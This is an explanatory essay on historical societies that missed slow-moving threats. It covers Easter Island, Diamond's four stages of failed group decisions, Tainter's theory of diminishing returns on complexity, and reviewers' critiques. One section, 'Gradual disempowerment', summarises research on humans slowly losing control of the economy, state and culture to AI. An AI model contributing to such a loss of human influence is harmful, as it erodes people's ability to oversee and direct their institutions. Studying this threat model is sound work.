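# Historical societies that failed to notice or act on slow-moving threats, and what they suggest about AI

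## What it means for a society to miss a slow threat

Some past societies declined while a harmful change, such as the loss of forest or a drying climate, built up over generations. Historians and archaeologists disagree about whether the people overlooked the change, noticed it but did not act, or could have done nothing useful about it. The standard example is Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, 3,700 km west of South America. Polynesian voyagers reached it by about 1250, and their descendants cleared its forest. The geographer Jared Diamond, who made the story famous, recalled in his 2003 lecture *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* that his students had asked what the islanders said as they cut down the last palm tree. In *Collapse* (2005), he suggested that nobody remarked on it, because the forest had thinned so gradually that only the oldest people could remember tall palms,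 and by the end there were only saplings to clear.

The familiar story of Easter Island's collapse may be wrong. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues accept that people deforested the island, but their analysis of 15 ancient genomes in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024) rules out the severe population crash that the usual account places in the 1600s. It is even harder to know what the islanders noticed. Diamond suspects that they forgot the forest, but he offers this as only part of the answer.

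### Slow threats, complexity and collapse

A slow threat is a harmful trend whose change from one year to the next is small beside ordinary variation. Diamond illustrates the idea with global warming: an average rise of 0.01 degrees a year, hidden among summers that differ from one another by several degrees. His figures are only illustrative, but they allow a rough calculation of how long such a trend stays hidden. Suppose that temperatures rise along a straight line by *b* degrees a year, and that individual years scatter independently around the line with a standard deviation of σ. An observer who fits a line to the readings can be fairly sure of the trend once the fitted slope reaches twice its standard error. That takes about *n* years, where

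*n* ≈ (48σ² / *b*²)^(1/3)

If the trend *b* is 0.01 degrees a year and the noise σ is 2 degrees, detecting the trend takes about 125 years, longer than anyone's life. Averaging readings from many places could reduce σ to 0.2 degrees and the wait to about 27 years. An office that keeps good records can therefore detect a trend that is too slow for any one person to notice from memory.

In this literature, complexity means the number of specialised roles, levels of administration and institutions in a society, together with the means of coordinating them. According to *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1988), the standard archaeological treatment, a hunter-gatherer society has at most a few dozen distinct social roles, while modern European censuses list between 10,000 and 20,000 occupations. Tainter treats complexity as a continuous scale with no threshold at which it begins, so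 villages as well as empires can lose it.

Tainter defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". The level must have lasted, or been building, for more than one or two generations, so he excludes the Carolingian Empire as a failed attempt at empire building. The loss must be substantial and take no more than a few decades. He classes slower or smaller losses as weakness and decline. The signs he lists are mostly political and economic, including weaker central control, less specialisation, less trade, fewer monuments, and a smaller territory under one government. Population often falls too, as a cause or a consequence, but the definition does not require it.

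Diamond defines collapse more broadly than Tainter, as a drastic fall in population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both, across a considerable area and for a long time. A fall in population alone is enough. Diamond also considers how long the low state lasts, whereas Tainter considers how fast a society enters it. Diamond excludes milder declines, such as ordinary swings of fortune, conquest by a close neighbour and the replacement of one ruling elite by another, but he concedes that the cut-off is arbitrary.

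The Kachin of highland Burma show how much the choice of definition matters. Their communities move between egalitarian, ranked and feudal forms of organisation. When followers grow disaffected, a ranked community becomes egalitarian, and in time ranks emerge again. Tainter, who takes the case from the anthropologist Edmund Leach, counts the loss of hierarchy as a collapse. It hardly qualifies by Diamond's definition, because the change is local, it reverses, and nothing in Tainter's account suggests that the population fell. Conversely, an epidemic that halved a country's population for a century but left its government standing would be a collapse for Diamond but not for Tainter.

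Neither Diamond nor Tainter applies his own definition of collapse strictly. In *Perspectives on Diamond's Collapse* (2005), a set of reviews by Peter de Menocal, Edward Cook and others, Tainter called Diamond's definition useful but complained that Diamond did not apply it rigorously, because he also calls a future of lower living standards and higher risks a collapse. The complaint is fair, but Tainter's own cases don't fit easily within the few decades his definition allows. In Mycenaean Greece, by his figures, the number of occupied settlements fell from 320 in the thirteenth century BC to 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh. Even so, his definition is better for comparing cases, because it specifies both what a society must lose to count as collapsed and how quickly.

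"Slow" here describes only how a threat develops. A slow threat may end in a sudden collapse, in a long decline, or in little harm if people adapt. For example, the royal house of China's Western Zhou dynasty began to lose power as early as 934 BC. Over the next century and a half, regional lords increasingly neglected their obligations and invasions grew more frequent. Then in 771 BC invaders killed the king and sacked the capital.

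### Four ways to go wrong

Diamond sorts the ways groups fail into four kinds, though he admits the boundaries between them are fuzzy. A group may fail to foresee a problem, fail to notice it once it has arrived, notice it but not try to solve it, or try to solve it and not succeed.

Farmers in a dry valley with salt deep in the ground could lose their fields in several ways. If they have never irrigated such land, they have no reason to expect that their water will draw the salt up to the roots. Once the salt starts to rise, harvests fall slightly each decade, and the farmers may not notice because harvests vary much more from year to year. A later generation may understand the problem, but the canals stay open because the landowners who profit from the extra crop live upstream, where the soil is still good. Or everyone may agree to rest the fields every other year, and the salt remains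 anyway. An archaeologist digging there a thousand years later would find salty ground and empty houses in every case. Better records would have helped the farmers who did not notice the decline, but not those whose landlords lived upstream.

People have explained Easter Island's deforestation as different kinds of failure. Diamond thinks the islanders forgot what the forest had been, which is a failure to notice. Patrick Kirch, an archaeologist of the Pacific writing in the same set of reviews, thinks they lacked a critical understanding of how their environment worked and so did not take steps that might have saved them. That is closer to a failure of foresight. Diamond's students wondered whether the tree-cutters had talked about their jobs or their property rights, which would make it a failure to act.

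### Four questions to ask of any case

Before anyone can say that a society failed to perceive a slow threat, and that the failure mattered, four questions need answers:

1. Was there a harmful slow trend?
2. Could people then have detected it?
3. Did they fail to notice it or to act?
4. Would acting have helped?

A society can miss a slow threat only if there was a harmful trend to notice, but a trend can be real without being what brought the society down. De Menocal and Cook, who study past climates, see very solid evidence that the Anasazi of the American Southwest, the Maya and the Akkadians of Mesopotamia all went through droughts lasting decades or longer, and that none of the three survived intact. They still decline to call drought the deciding cause, because the archaeological remains cannot settle the matter and there is equally strong evidence that each society had already been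 growing more fragile, socially and economically.

Saying that a society failed to notice a threat implies that it could have noticed. Yet Diamond classes several problems as failures to perceive even though, by his own account, nobody could have perceived them. The first farmers on the Polynesian island of Mangareva, for example, exhausted soil nutrients that only modern chemical analysis can measure, and they could not have told from their lush surroundings how poor the soil was. It is odd to blame their failed farming on inattention. A fair judgement has to start from the instruments, records and memories that people had at the time.

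Diamond and Tainter disagree most sharply about whether people failed to notice threats or failed to act on them. Tainter thought it reasonable to presume that administrators take rational steps when they see a resource base deteriorating, since managing shortages is among the things complex societies do best. To assume that they sat idle requires, he wrote, "a leap of faith". Diamond answers that this has happened repeatedly. But most of his ancient cases establish only that the damage occurred, which could also have happened because people saw it coming and deadlocked, or because they tried a remedy that failed. Tainter's presumption also lacks evidence of what particular administrators knew, since it rests on what administrators are supposed to do.

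The anthropologist Alf Hornborg, another of the 2005 reviewers, objects that neither the Maya nor medieval Iceland was a single managerial unit that could choose to fail or succeed, and that Diamond underrates power and conflicts of interest. A farmer may see the soil deteriorating but have no way to reach the king, who may see it too but live well enough off the harvest not to mind. Saying that "the Maya did not notice" therefore requires evidence about particular people in particular positions.

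People can also fail to perceive a threat that they could not have stopped, but then the failure does not explain what became of them. De Menocal and Cook describe almost 400 years of elevated aridity in the western United States between 900 and 1300. The Anasazi could not have brought back the rain, but they could store water, change crops or leave. A planned departure can look much like a collapse to archaeologists. Nobody could have prevented the drought of the 1930s Dust Bowl either, but American farmers had ploughed up the Great Plains with little regard for conserving the soil, which they could change. According to de Menocal and Cook, the country learned from its mistakes and withstood later droughts better, including a six-year drought in the 1950s.

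No single kind of evidence can answer all four questions for an ancient society.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy records: natural archives of past climate, such as tree rings and cave deposits | Whether there was a slow trend, and how large | No information about what people knew |
| Excavation and ancient DNA | Whether the trend did harm, and sometimes what people tried | Knowledge and argument seldom leave remains |
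| Written records | What some people noticed, and what they ordered | Scribes chose their subjects: the Maya wrote about kings and astronomy, not the weather |
| Statistical comparison of many societies | Whether a pattern holds beyond a few famous cases | Little detail on any one decision |
| Mathematical models | Whether acting earlier could have helped | Results depend on the assumptions |
| Experiments and surveys | How well living people notice slow change | Volunteers are not a government |
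| Modern cases with documented warnings | Who knew what, when, and what they did | Modern societies have instruments and archives that ancient ones lacked |

Archaeologists occasionally find evidence that people prepared for trouble. Tainter notes that the Mycenaeans cut through solid rock, at great labour, to develop water sources inside the citadels of Mycenae, Tiryns and Athens, and that the well at Athens, at least, seems to date from the time of the destructions. The people who ordered the work presumably expected a siege. But a siege is a sudden danger, and nobody can tell from a well shaft whether its builders had also noticed a slower change behind the violence.

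### Gradual disempowerment

Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence have begun to ask a version of the question that Diamond's students asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces human participation in them. Companies, governments and individuals could bring this about by following their own local incentives, without any sudden seizure of control by machines. The paper argues that people would "not necessarily" notice and coordinate to stop it.

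"Gradual Disempowerment" rests on the historical claim that economies, states and cultures have served human interests tolerably well because they could not run without people. Even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their security services, and rulers who depend on taxes have had to keep taxpayers productive and more or less cooperative. To show what happens when that dependence weakens, the paper cites the rentier state, which lives largely on oil or similar revenue and so has less need to answer to its citizens. It also calls for historical analysis of similar dynamics in past technological transitions, as part of learning to track how a loss of human influence in one area spreads to others.

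Past collapses only partly fit this worry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. That future need not count as a collapse for Tainter or Diamond. Population could hold steady while institutions multiplied and trade grew, so someone watching for the usual signs of collapse would see none. Past societies are therefore better evidence on whether people notice and respond to slow change than on what disempowerment would look like from the inside. On the latter, Kulveit and colleagues concede that the importance of society's dependence on human labour and thought is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence".

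## Diamond's four stages of failed group decisions

Diamond arranges the four kinds of failure in a sequence, from failing to anticipate a problem to failing to solve it. He presented the sequence in a New York lecture in March 2003 and at greater length in chapter 14 of *Collapse*. He lists several causes for each stage and draws his examples from modern Montana as well as ancient societies. He acknowledges that the archaeologist Thomas McGovern and colleagues published a partly similar sequence in 1988 to explain why the Norse in Greenland neither noticed nor solved their environmental problems.

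### Failing to anticipate

People may not foresee a problem because they have never met one like it. Diamond's example in the lecture is forest fires in Montana. Settlers came from Europe and the eastern United States, where the climate is wet and fallen wood rots. In Montana's dry forests, fallen wood piles up until one of the frequent small fires burns it off. The settlers wanted to save valuable timber, so they put the fires out. For nearly a century, the US Forest Service aimed to extinguish every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. The fuel accumulated until some fires grew too big to control.

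Groups also forget past problems. After a severe drought in the 1950s, the citizens of Tucson, Arizona, swore to manage their water better, but they soon returned to building golf courses and watering their gardens. Diamond thinks forgetting is a greater danger for people without writing, or for those who, like the Maya, did not write about the weather. Tucson's citizens, however, still had information about the drought and had lost interest in it.

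Diamond's example of false analogy is the Norse settlement of Iceland, which began around 870. The settlers knew the soils of Norway and Britain, which were glacial clay too heavy for the wind to move. Iceland looked familiar because it had many of the same trees, but its soil was windblown volcanic ash, which Diamond describes as being as light as talcum powder. When the settlers cleared the forest for pasture, the wind carried the ash away, and by his account half of the topsoil had gone into the ocean within a few generations. Diamond infers the settlers' reasoning from what they did, but they might also have cleared the land if they had never thought about the soil, or if they had worried about it but needed the grass.

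### Failing to perceive

The causes of some problems are invisible. Miners of sulfide ores in Montana, for instance, could not see the copper and acid dissolved in the water that ran out of their mines.

In other cases somebody could see the problem, but the people in charge were too far away to notice it. When Diamond wrote, the largest private landowner in Montana was a timber company based 400 miles away in Seattle, and he suggests that its executives may not have realised how badly weeds had spread through their forests. He contrasts them with the people of Tikopia, a tiny Pacific island, and of the New Guinea highland valleys, who have managed their resources successfully for more than a thousand years, partly because everyone knows the whole territory. People in a large company or state cannot all know its territory that well, but it can send its managers to inspect it.

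Diamond thinks that groups most often fail to perceive a problem when it is a slow trend hidden by wide fluctuations. He says that politicians call this "creeping normalcy". His description covers two difficulties. Fluctuations make a trend hard to detect, but good records can solve this. People's idea of what is normal also shifts with the decline, which can happen even without fluctuations.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose that something declines by exactly *b* every year, and that people compare each year with the average of the previous *k* years. The loss they see is

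*b*(*k* + 1)/2

which does not depend on how long the decline has lasted. If they compare with the last five years, they see a loss of 3*b* in the tenth year and still only 3*b* in the hundredth. Someone who went away and came back after 42 years would see a loss of 42*b*, fourteen times as much.

As a teenager, Diamond spent the summers of 1953 and 1956 in Montana's Big Hole Basin, where snow lay on the mountaintops all summer. When he returned in 1998, the snow had almost gone, and in 2001 and 2003 it melted entirely. His friends who had stayed in Montana were less aware of the change because they compared each summer with the last few. Diamond calls this landscape amnesia. The story illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence for it, since it relies on one man's memory of two summers that may have been unusually snowy.

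Diamond explains the felling of Easter Island's palms in the same way. In Japan, by contrast, he thinks deforestation under the early Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who came to power in the seventeenth century, spread so quickly that the government could recognise it and act. If he is right, people may cope better with a threat that grows fast enough to alarm them.

### Failing to try

Diamond calls failure to try the most frequent and most surprising of the four stages. Its most common form is what economists call rational behaviour, where some people gain by letting the problem continue. A few people tend to gain a lot each, while many others each lose too little to make a fight worthwhile. Until 1971 Montana had no law requiring mining companies to clean up when they closed a mine. After the state passed one, companies found they could take out the ore and then declare bankruptcy,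 leaving the public with cleanup costs of about $500 million.

The same reasoning can ruin a shared resource. Each fisherman expects others to catch any fish he leaves in the sea, so they all catch as much as they can. Diamond does not treat this "tragedy of the commons" as inevitable, because people have kept some shared fisheries, forests and water supplies going for centuries. A government can impose quotas, or the users can divide the resource into private holdings. Users can also police themselves if they resemble and trust one another, expect to share a future and leave the resource to their children, are free to organise, and know exactly who may use what. Montana ranchers who share irrigation water elect a commissioner and now mostly obey him instead of going to court. An international logging company on a short lease expects no such future in the place, so it cuts the forest as fast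 as it can and moves to another country.

Elite insulation means that decision-makers are protected from the harm their decisions do to others. Diamond's modern example is the rich in the United States, who increasingly live in gated compounds and drink bottled water. If the streets outside become dangerous or the tap water turns bad, they suffer less than their neighbours, so they have less reason to spend money on either. He contrasts them with the rich in the Netherlands. On a visit to a polder, an area of drained land protected by dikes, his Dutch colleagues told him that they were 22 feet below sea level, and that rich and poor both lived down in the polders and would all drown if a dike burst. After a storm flooded the polders of Zeeland in February 1953 and killed nearly 2,000 people, the country spent billions of dollars on stronger barriers.

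The Dutch case is weaker support for Diamond's argument than it first appears. Dutch politicians lived below sea level before the 1953 flood too, so they already had a motive to build stronger barriers, but it took the flood to make the country build them. Rulers can also escape the consequences of a slow threat even when they live like everyone else. If the soil will last another sixty years, a chief who lives in the same kind of hut as his people, as Diamond says New Guinea's highland leaders do, may be dead before the harvest fails.

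Competition for status can also keep rulers from changing course. In Diamond's account, leaders on Easter Island and among the Maya kept their standing by putting up bigger monuments than their rivals. A chief who built smaller ones to save trees would have lost his position. Making him share the harm from deforestation would not have been enough to stop him, since he might already have suffered from it as much as anyone else.

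Short horizons are another reason groups do not try to solve a problem. Poor fishermen on tropical reefs use dynamite and cyanide to feed their children today, knowing that they are destroying their own livelihood. Governments similarly neglect slower problems when urgent business takes up their attention. A friend of Diamond's who visited Washington after the 2000 elections found that the new leaders had a "90-day focus" and discussed only problems that might become disasters within that time. Economists can justify a short view by discounting. If money earns interest at a rate *r*, a harvest worth *V* in *t* years is worth *V*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. At 5 per cent, fish worth $100 in fifty years are worth about $9 now, so an owner who cares only about money would sacrifice them for $10 today, at the expense of future consumers who cannot vote yet.

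Groups may also keep to a harmful course because it is tied to something they value. According to Diamond, Montanans have been slow to deal with the damage from mining, logging and ranching because those industries once supported the state's economy and became part of its pioneer identity. He relates this to the sunk-cost effect, people's reluctance to abandon a policy they have already invested heavily in. He admits, though, that it is hard to tell in advance which values to give up. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania yielded to Russia without a fight in 1939, Finland fought and stayed independent, and Hungary fought in 1956 and lost. Nobody could have known beforehand that only the Finns would succeed. If so, someone who calls a people's loyalty to its values a mistake may be saying little more than that things turned out badly.

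### The survey below the dam

Psychological denial, which Diamond classes as a speculative cause, means suppressing a perception because it is too painful. In his lecture, published on the website Edge, he illustrates it with a survey that asks people living in a narrow valley below a high dam how worried they are that it will burst. Reported worry is low far downstream, rises towards the dam and peaks a few miles below it. Closer in, it falls to zero among the people directly under the dam, who would certainly drown if it burst.

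The survey cannot be traced. Diamond names no pollster, dam or date in either the lecture or the book, and lists no source for it in the further reading for chapter 14. Such a study would be easy to do. In *Effect of distance upon risk perception*, Maderthaner, Guttmann and colleagues (1978) asked 148 people, including groups living 0.5 km and 1.4 km from a nuclear installation, to rate the hazard of living near seven kinds of facility. These included an airport, an oil refinery and a prison, but no dam.

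Anecdotal evidence also points the other way. In High Country News' *Tolt River dam false alarms prompt worry and distrust*, people in Carnation, a town below a dam near Seattle, describe lasting anxiety. One reviewed her escape plans every night. These residents had been through false alarms, so they may be unusual. Even if Diamond's figures are real, denial is only one possible explanation. Nervous people may have moved away from the dam, or those who stayed may have heard more from its engineers. Until someone finds Diamond's survey, it is better to treat it as a parable.

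### Failing to solve, and succeeding

A group that does try to solve a problem may find it too hard. Montana spends more than $100 million a year fighting weeds such as leafy spurge, whose roots go down 20 feet, and the weeds are still there. A group may also do too little, too late, as happened with Florida's dusky seaside sparrow. Officials argued over whether its habitat was becoming critically small. By the time the government agreed, in the late 1980s, to buy what remained for $5 million, the land was in such poor condition that the sparrows there died out. People then argued about cross-breeding the last captive birds with a related kind until those birds were too old to breed. Edge's text of the lecture includes a similar story about foxes in Tasmania.

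Diamond insists that failure is not the rule. In the lecture he names five societies that recognised the risk of deforestation and either replanted or managed their forests well: the Inca Empire, the New Guinea highlanders, eighteenth-century Japan, nineteenth-century Germany and the chiefdom of Tonga. In the book he adds the chiefs of Tikopia, who had the island's destructive pigs killed even though pigs have high status in that part of the Pacific.

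Shoguns and Inca emperors achieved these successes by giving orders from above, and highland villagers by managing their own valleys. Diamond says part of the difference between success and failure comes from the environment, since some places are harder to live in. As for why the Inca replanted and the Easter Islanders did not, he concedes that the answer depends partly on the quirks of individuals and "will defy prediction".

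### Who decides for a society?

Several of the 2005 reviewers in *Current Anthropology* doubted that a whole society can make decisions in the way Diamond describes. Hornborg denied that the Maya or the medieval Icelanders were a single managerial unit, and he sees such peoples as parts of larger regional or global systems in which some places grow richer at the expense of others. The geographer David Demeritt objects that treating societies as undifferentiated wholes hides who wins and who loses. He adds that Diamond keeps changing the unit he analyzes. It is a nation in the chapters on Rwanda and China but smaller in the one on Montana, and Diamond addresses his closing advice both to individual readers and to humanity at large. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz made the same complaint in *The New York Review of Books* that year. He wrote that Diamond seems to regard societies as "collective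 persons" who intend, decide and choose.

Diamond does allow for conflicts inside a society when he explains why groups fail to try, as with mining companies and taxpayers. The complaint applies more strongly to his account of perception. The Seattle timber company failed to perceive its weeds only in the sense that its executives did not know about them. A forester who walked the land every week may have known about them and had nobody to tell. Similarly, Diamond writes that the medieval Greenlanders had difficulty recognising that their climate was getting colder, but he does not say which Greenlanders.

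### Islands and nations

Hornborg lists more than a dozen of Diamond's comparisons across time and place, including Easter Islanders with Hollywood moguls, Maya kings with American chief executives, and the Greenland Norse with the Soviet Union. He thinks it bizarre to compare the fate of a few dozen people on Henderson Island, in the South Pacific, with the prospects of China or Australia. He also finds it ironic, because Diamond names false analogy as a reason societies fail to anticipate problems.

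Patrick Kirch, whose excavations supplied much of the evidence on Mangareva and Tikopia, defends the comparisons. He and the ecologist Peter Vitousek have argued that islands can serve as model systems, places small enough for researchers to work out how people and ecosystems affect each other. He praises Diamond for combining studies that specialists had kept separate, and he thinks the account of Easter Island is mostly accurate. His main correction is that the loss of seabirds made it harder for the island's forest to grow back. More than 20 species lived there when the Polynesians arrived, and their droppings fertilised the forest with phosphorus and nitrogen from the sea. Early islanders killed nearly all the birds, and only two species survived into historic times.

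Kirch's argument works better for ecology than for politics. Seabirds fertilise soil in much the same way wherever they nest, but Tikopians could govern themselves from the bottom up because everyone on a tiny island had a stake in the outcome. That does not carry over to a country of a billion people. The islands were also not always isolated. Demeritt complains that Diamond tends to treat his cases as closed systems, while Kirch points out that the people of Pitcairn and Henderson depended on voyages from Mangareva, which stopped after Mangareva had its own problems with deforestation. Diamond does tell that story, and it is one of his better cases because the cause lay on another island.

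The choice of cases is a further weakness. A reviewer in American Scientist observed that Diamond picked them for their value as warnings or, with Montana and New Guinea, because he liked the places and already knew something about them. Cases chosen this way can show that a kind of failure happens but not how often, so his claims about which failures are most frequent are impressions.

### What a checklist can do

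The anthropologist Richard McElreath objects that Diamond lists the logically possible mistakes without a theory of why societies solve some problems well and others badly. In his sketch of such a theory, institutions could spread because societies without them die out, because societies with them grow faster or conquer their neighbours, or because neighbours copy them. If institutions spread mainly through conquest, existing societies should be good at war but not necessarily ready for an environmental crisis. Societies should be better prepared for such a crisis, but not necessarily good at war, if institutions spread because societies without them died in droughts.

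Soltis and colleagues concluded from a survey of New Guinea's history that competition between groups would take many hundreds of years to spread social complexity. Copying can be much faster. The Irakia Awa of Papua New Guinea saw that their neighbours, the Fore, were better off, and set out to adopt the Fore's economic and ritual institutions. But a rich neighbour whom people copy may be rich because he is using up his land. McElreath offers these as possibilities, not findings, but researchers could test them.

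No failed decision could contradict Diamond's four stages, because any group that does not solve a problem must have failed to foresee it, failed to notice it, not tried to solve it, or tried and failed. The stages are also loose enough that one case can fit several of them. Diamond classifies fire suppression in the American West as a failure to anticipate in his lecture and as an attempted solution that backfired in his book.

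Diamond has moved Easter Island between stages even more. In *The Lessons of Easter Island*, a 1995 Discover article, he suspected that carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs would have overridden anybody who warned about the trees, which makes it a failure to try. In the 2003 lecture he said that it "wasn't a subtle mistake". In *Cocooned by privilege but driving on the edge*, a 2005 article for Times Higher Education, he wrote that the islanders had no way to know the consequences, and in *Collapse* he blamed landscape amnesia along with religion and rivalry between chiefs. Several of these explanations could be true of different people at different times. Diamond has no evidence of what any islander knew that would let him choose between them.

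The list still helps show what that evidence would have to be. Someone who suspects a particular failure can ask what traces it would have left and what might have prevented it.

| Suspected failure | Evidence that would support it | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten experience | An earlier case, and leaders who made no use of any record of it | Records that officials have to consult |
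| Distant managers | People on the spot knew, and those in charge did not | Inspections and a way to report upwards |
| Creeping normality | Complaints about this year's loss but not about the total | Comparison with a fixed starting year |
| Elite insulation | Leaders knew, and escaped the harm themselves | Making leaders share the cost |
| Too little, too late | Orders or building works aimed at the problem, well after it began | Earlier action, if anything could have worked |

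Diamond hopes that planners who know the causes of failure will avoid them, and his best example is President Kennedy. In 1961 Kennedy and his advisers agreed too quickly on the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, keeping their doubts to themselves. Kennedy then thought hard about what had gone wrong, and in the missile crisis of 1962 he told many of the same people to be sceptical, had them meet in separate groups, and sometimes left the room so that he would not sway them. These decisions went far better. But everyone involved already agreed that Soviet missiles in Cuba were a problem, and Diamond says it is uncertain how much group pressure contributes to bad decisions about problems that take decades or centuries to unfold.

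## Tainter's diminishing returns on complexity

Diamond's four stages are ways of failing to deal with a problem. Tainter thinks a society can also collapse after centuries of dealing with its problems quite well, even if nobody is inattentive or selfish, because each new solution tends to take more resources than earlier ones and achieve less.

In *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter reduces his theory to four propositions:

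1. Human societies are organisations for solving problems.
2. They need energy to keep running.
3. A more complex society costs more per person.
4. Spending on complexity often reaches a point where its marginal return falls.

The marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of spending or effort. Tainter argues that once it starts to fall, a society has less in reserve for disasters, and some of its members would be better off on their own.

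### Why solutions get more expensive

People often respond to a problem by adding offices, rules or specialists. In his 2005 review of Diamond, Tainter gives the example of the growth of bureaucracy and regulation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A group's size can also be a problem of this kind. The archaeologist Gregory Johnson, whom Tainter cites, showed that the burden of communication grows faster than the group. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If the hundred split into ten equal teams and only the leaders talk to other teams, the number of pairs falls to 495. This hierarchy reduces the burden of communication, but the leaders now spend time in meetings that they used to spend farming, and other people have to feed them.

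Returns fall mainly because people try the easiest solutions first. Farmers take the best land, and miners take the easiest ore to reach. Researchers begin with general knowledge, which is easy to obtain and widely useful, and move on to narrow questions that cost more to answer. Much of the later spending brings no visible improvement. If food supplies drop below about 2,000 calories per person a day, new canals and officials may restore that level, so people pay more to eat as they did before.

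Tainter argues that a society cannot simply stop adding complexity once it has a good balance between the benefits and the resources required, because new problems keep arising. Hunter-gatherers can scatter when food is short, and so can farmers while there is empty land nearby, but people in a crowded society usually have to solve the problem where they are.

To survive a severe drought or an invasion, a society needs reserves, such as stored grain or spare farmland. As its costs rise, it uses up these reserves on ordinary expenses. Suppose that at first only a once-in-a-thousand-years disaster can exhaust the reserves. The chance of at least one such disaster in a century is about 10 per cent. If the reserves shrink until a once-in-fifty-years disaster can exhaust them, the chance rises to about 87 per cent, although disasters are no more common than before. An archaeologist might then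 blame the last drought for the collapse, even if earlier generations had survived droughts just as bad.

Taxes rise while roads, bridges and irrigation canals fall into disrepair. Peasants can seldom overthrow a government without allies, but they can stop caring whether it survives, as Tainter says overtaxed peasants did in the later Roman Empire. Merchants and nobles may also try to break away. The government then has to spend more on persuading or forcing people to stay, which makes staying even less worthwhile.

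### The curve and a worked example

Tainter draws his theory as a hill-shaped curve, with the level of complexity along the bottom and the total benefit up the side. The curve climbs steeply at first. Past the point he labels C1, the total benefit still rises, but each addition brings less than the one before. The benefit peaks at C2, and further complexity makes people worse off. By C3, the benefit has dropped back to what it was at C1.

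Tainter expects people between C1 and C2 to feel more strain and look for alternatives, such as new religions, foreign ways of living, or more research and education. Taxes and prices rise. Between C2 and C3, groups compete for a shrinking economy, little is left for research, and rulers may impose rigid controls. Collapse becomes more likely after C1 and is a serious danger near C3.

Tainter gives no formula for the curve, but a simple one shows the logic. Let *C* be spending on complexity and *B* the total benefit, in the same invented units:

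*B* = 20*C* − *C*²

| Spending | Total benefit | Change in benefit from the last unit spent | Benefit minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84 | +9 | 78 |
| 10 | 100 | +1 | 90 |
| 14 | 84 | −7 | 70 |

A society that spends 14 units gets the same benefit as one that spends 6, so falling from 14 to 6 saves it 8 units without losing any benefit. The formula is simpler than Tainter's curve in that its marginal return falls from the beginning.

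The example also raises a difficulty for the theory, which is to explain why a society spending 14 would fall all the way to 6. It would do better to cut back to 10, which would save 4 units and raise the benefit by 16. Tainter's account of withdrawal suggests that this doesn't happen because nobody chooses the total. Each province compares its own taxes with what it gets in return. If enough provinces leave, complexity falls to whatever local resources can support, which may be well below the best level for everyone. Tainter's theory therefore depends on conflicts of interest too, although he gives them less attention than Diamond does.

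### Collapse as a saving

Tainter calls collapse "a rational, economizing process that may well benefit much of the population", because a simpler society can give people more in return for their effort. His clearest small example is the Chacoans of the San Juan Basin in the American Southwest. Their communities belonged to a regional system that evened out good and bad harvests between different places. As more communities joined, the land the system covered became less varied relative to its size. The system worked less well, just as the Chacoans were putting heavy resources into new buildings. Tainter argues that when the final drought came, they could have responded with still more organisation, but they abandoned the system because the effort would have outweighed the benefit.

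Tainter admits that collapse is a clear disaster for people who cannot produce their own food. A more serious objection to his claim that collapse saves costs is that some collapses, such as that of the Maya of the southern lowlands, came with a great loss of population, and people who starve do not benefit from lower costs. He answers that nobody knows whether the Maya population fell at the same time as their governments, or how many people moved away. He adds that a step can save costs in the short run and still prove harmful later. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, since a collapse followed by recovery and one followed by mass death would both fit it.

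Tainter also argues that a society can collapse only if no neighbour is strong enough to take it over. After the fall of Rome, a European state that dismantled its army and administration would have been easy to conquer, so states kept paying for both even when the returns were poor. Peasants had little to gain by withdrawing, because they would only have come under another lord. Tainter suggests that they pressed for a larger say in government instead.

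Tainter uses the same reasoning to explain why the many small states of Mycenaean Greece and the Maya lowlands collapsed at nearly the same time. No state could safely withdraw from the military competition on its own, and no outside power was near enough and strong enough to take over when they were all exhausted. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires, by contrast, had strong rivals, which took their territory piece by piece. Falling returns can therefore lead to slow decline or collapse, so one cannot use the theory to predict a collapse from a society's internal costs alone.

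### How new energy lifts the curve

A society can postpone the decline in returns by finding a new source of energy or a better technology. If a discovery changed the formula in the worked example to 30*C* − *C*², a society spending 14 would get a benefit of 224 instead of 84, and its last unit of spending would add 3 instead of subtracting 7. But the new peak would be at 15, only one unit higher than current spending. If problems keep arriving and people keep adding complexity, returns soon fall again.

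Ancient societies usually got new energy by conquest, which gave them the conquered people's stored wealth and part of their yearly harvest. Tainter says the gains are highest at the start, when there is plunder to take. Later the conqueror has to pay for garrisons and officials, and the conquered may win rights that make them harder to exploit. Each further conquest also lengthens the border and the journey from the capital. Rein Taagepera, whose work Tainter cites, found that the territory of empires tends to grow slowly, then quickly, and then level off.

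Industrial societies have used fossil fuels instead. In *Sustainability of Complex Societies* (1995), Tainter argues that they will need to develop more energy to solve global problems. In *Fragile & Impermanent*, a Utah State University article, Gilbert reports Tainter's view that the period of borrowed energy from oil is nearing its end, though Tainter also expects humanity to muddle through. Technology can help in the same way, and AI might do so by making research cheaper, but technology does not always reduce costs. Tainter cites Carter's study of the United States economy, which found that technological change between 1947 and 1958 added about $14 billion to the cost of meeting the same national demand.

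### Would people sit by and watch?

Many writers have blamed collapses on exhausted soil, forests or water. Tainter objects that these theories assume societies "sit by and watch the encroaching weakness". His objection rests partly on a general faith in administrators, but the stronger evidence for it is that similar shortages have had opposite results. A study of the Hohokam, another people of the American Southwest, attributed a collapse in one period and an increase in complexity in another to environmental deterioration. In England, according to Wilkinson, the loss of forests in the late Middle Ages and afterwards spurred economic development and was partly responsible for the Industrial Revolution. A shortage therefore explains little about a collapse unless we also know why that society responded badly to it.

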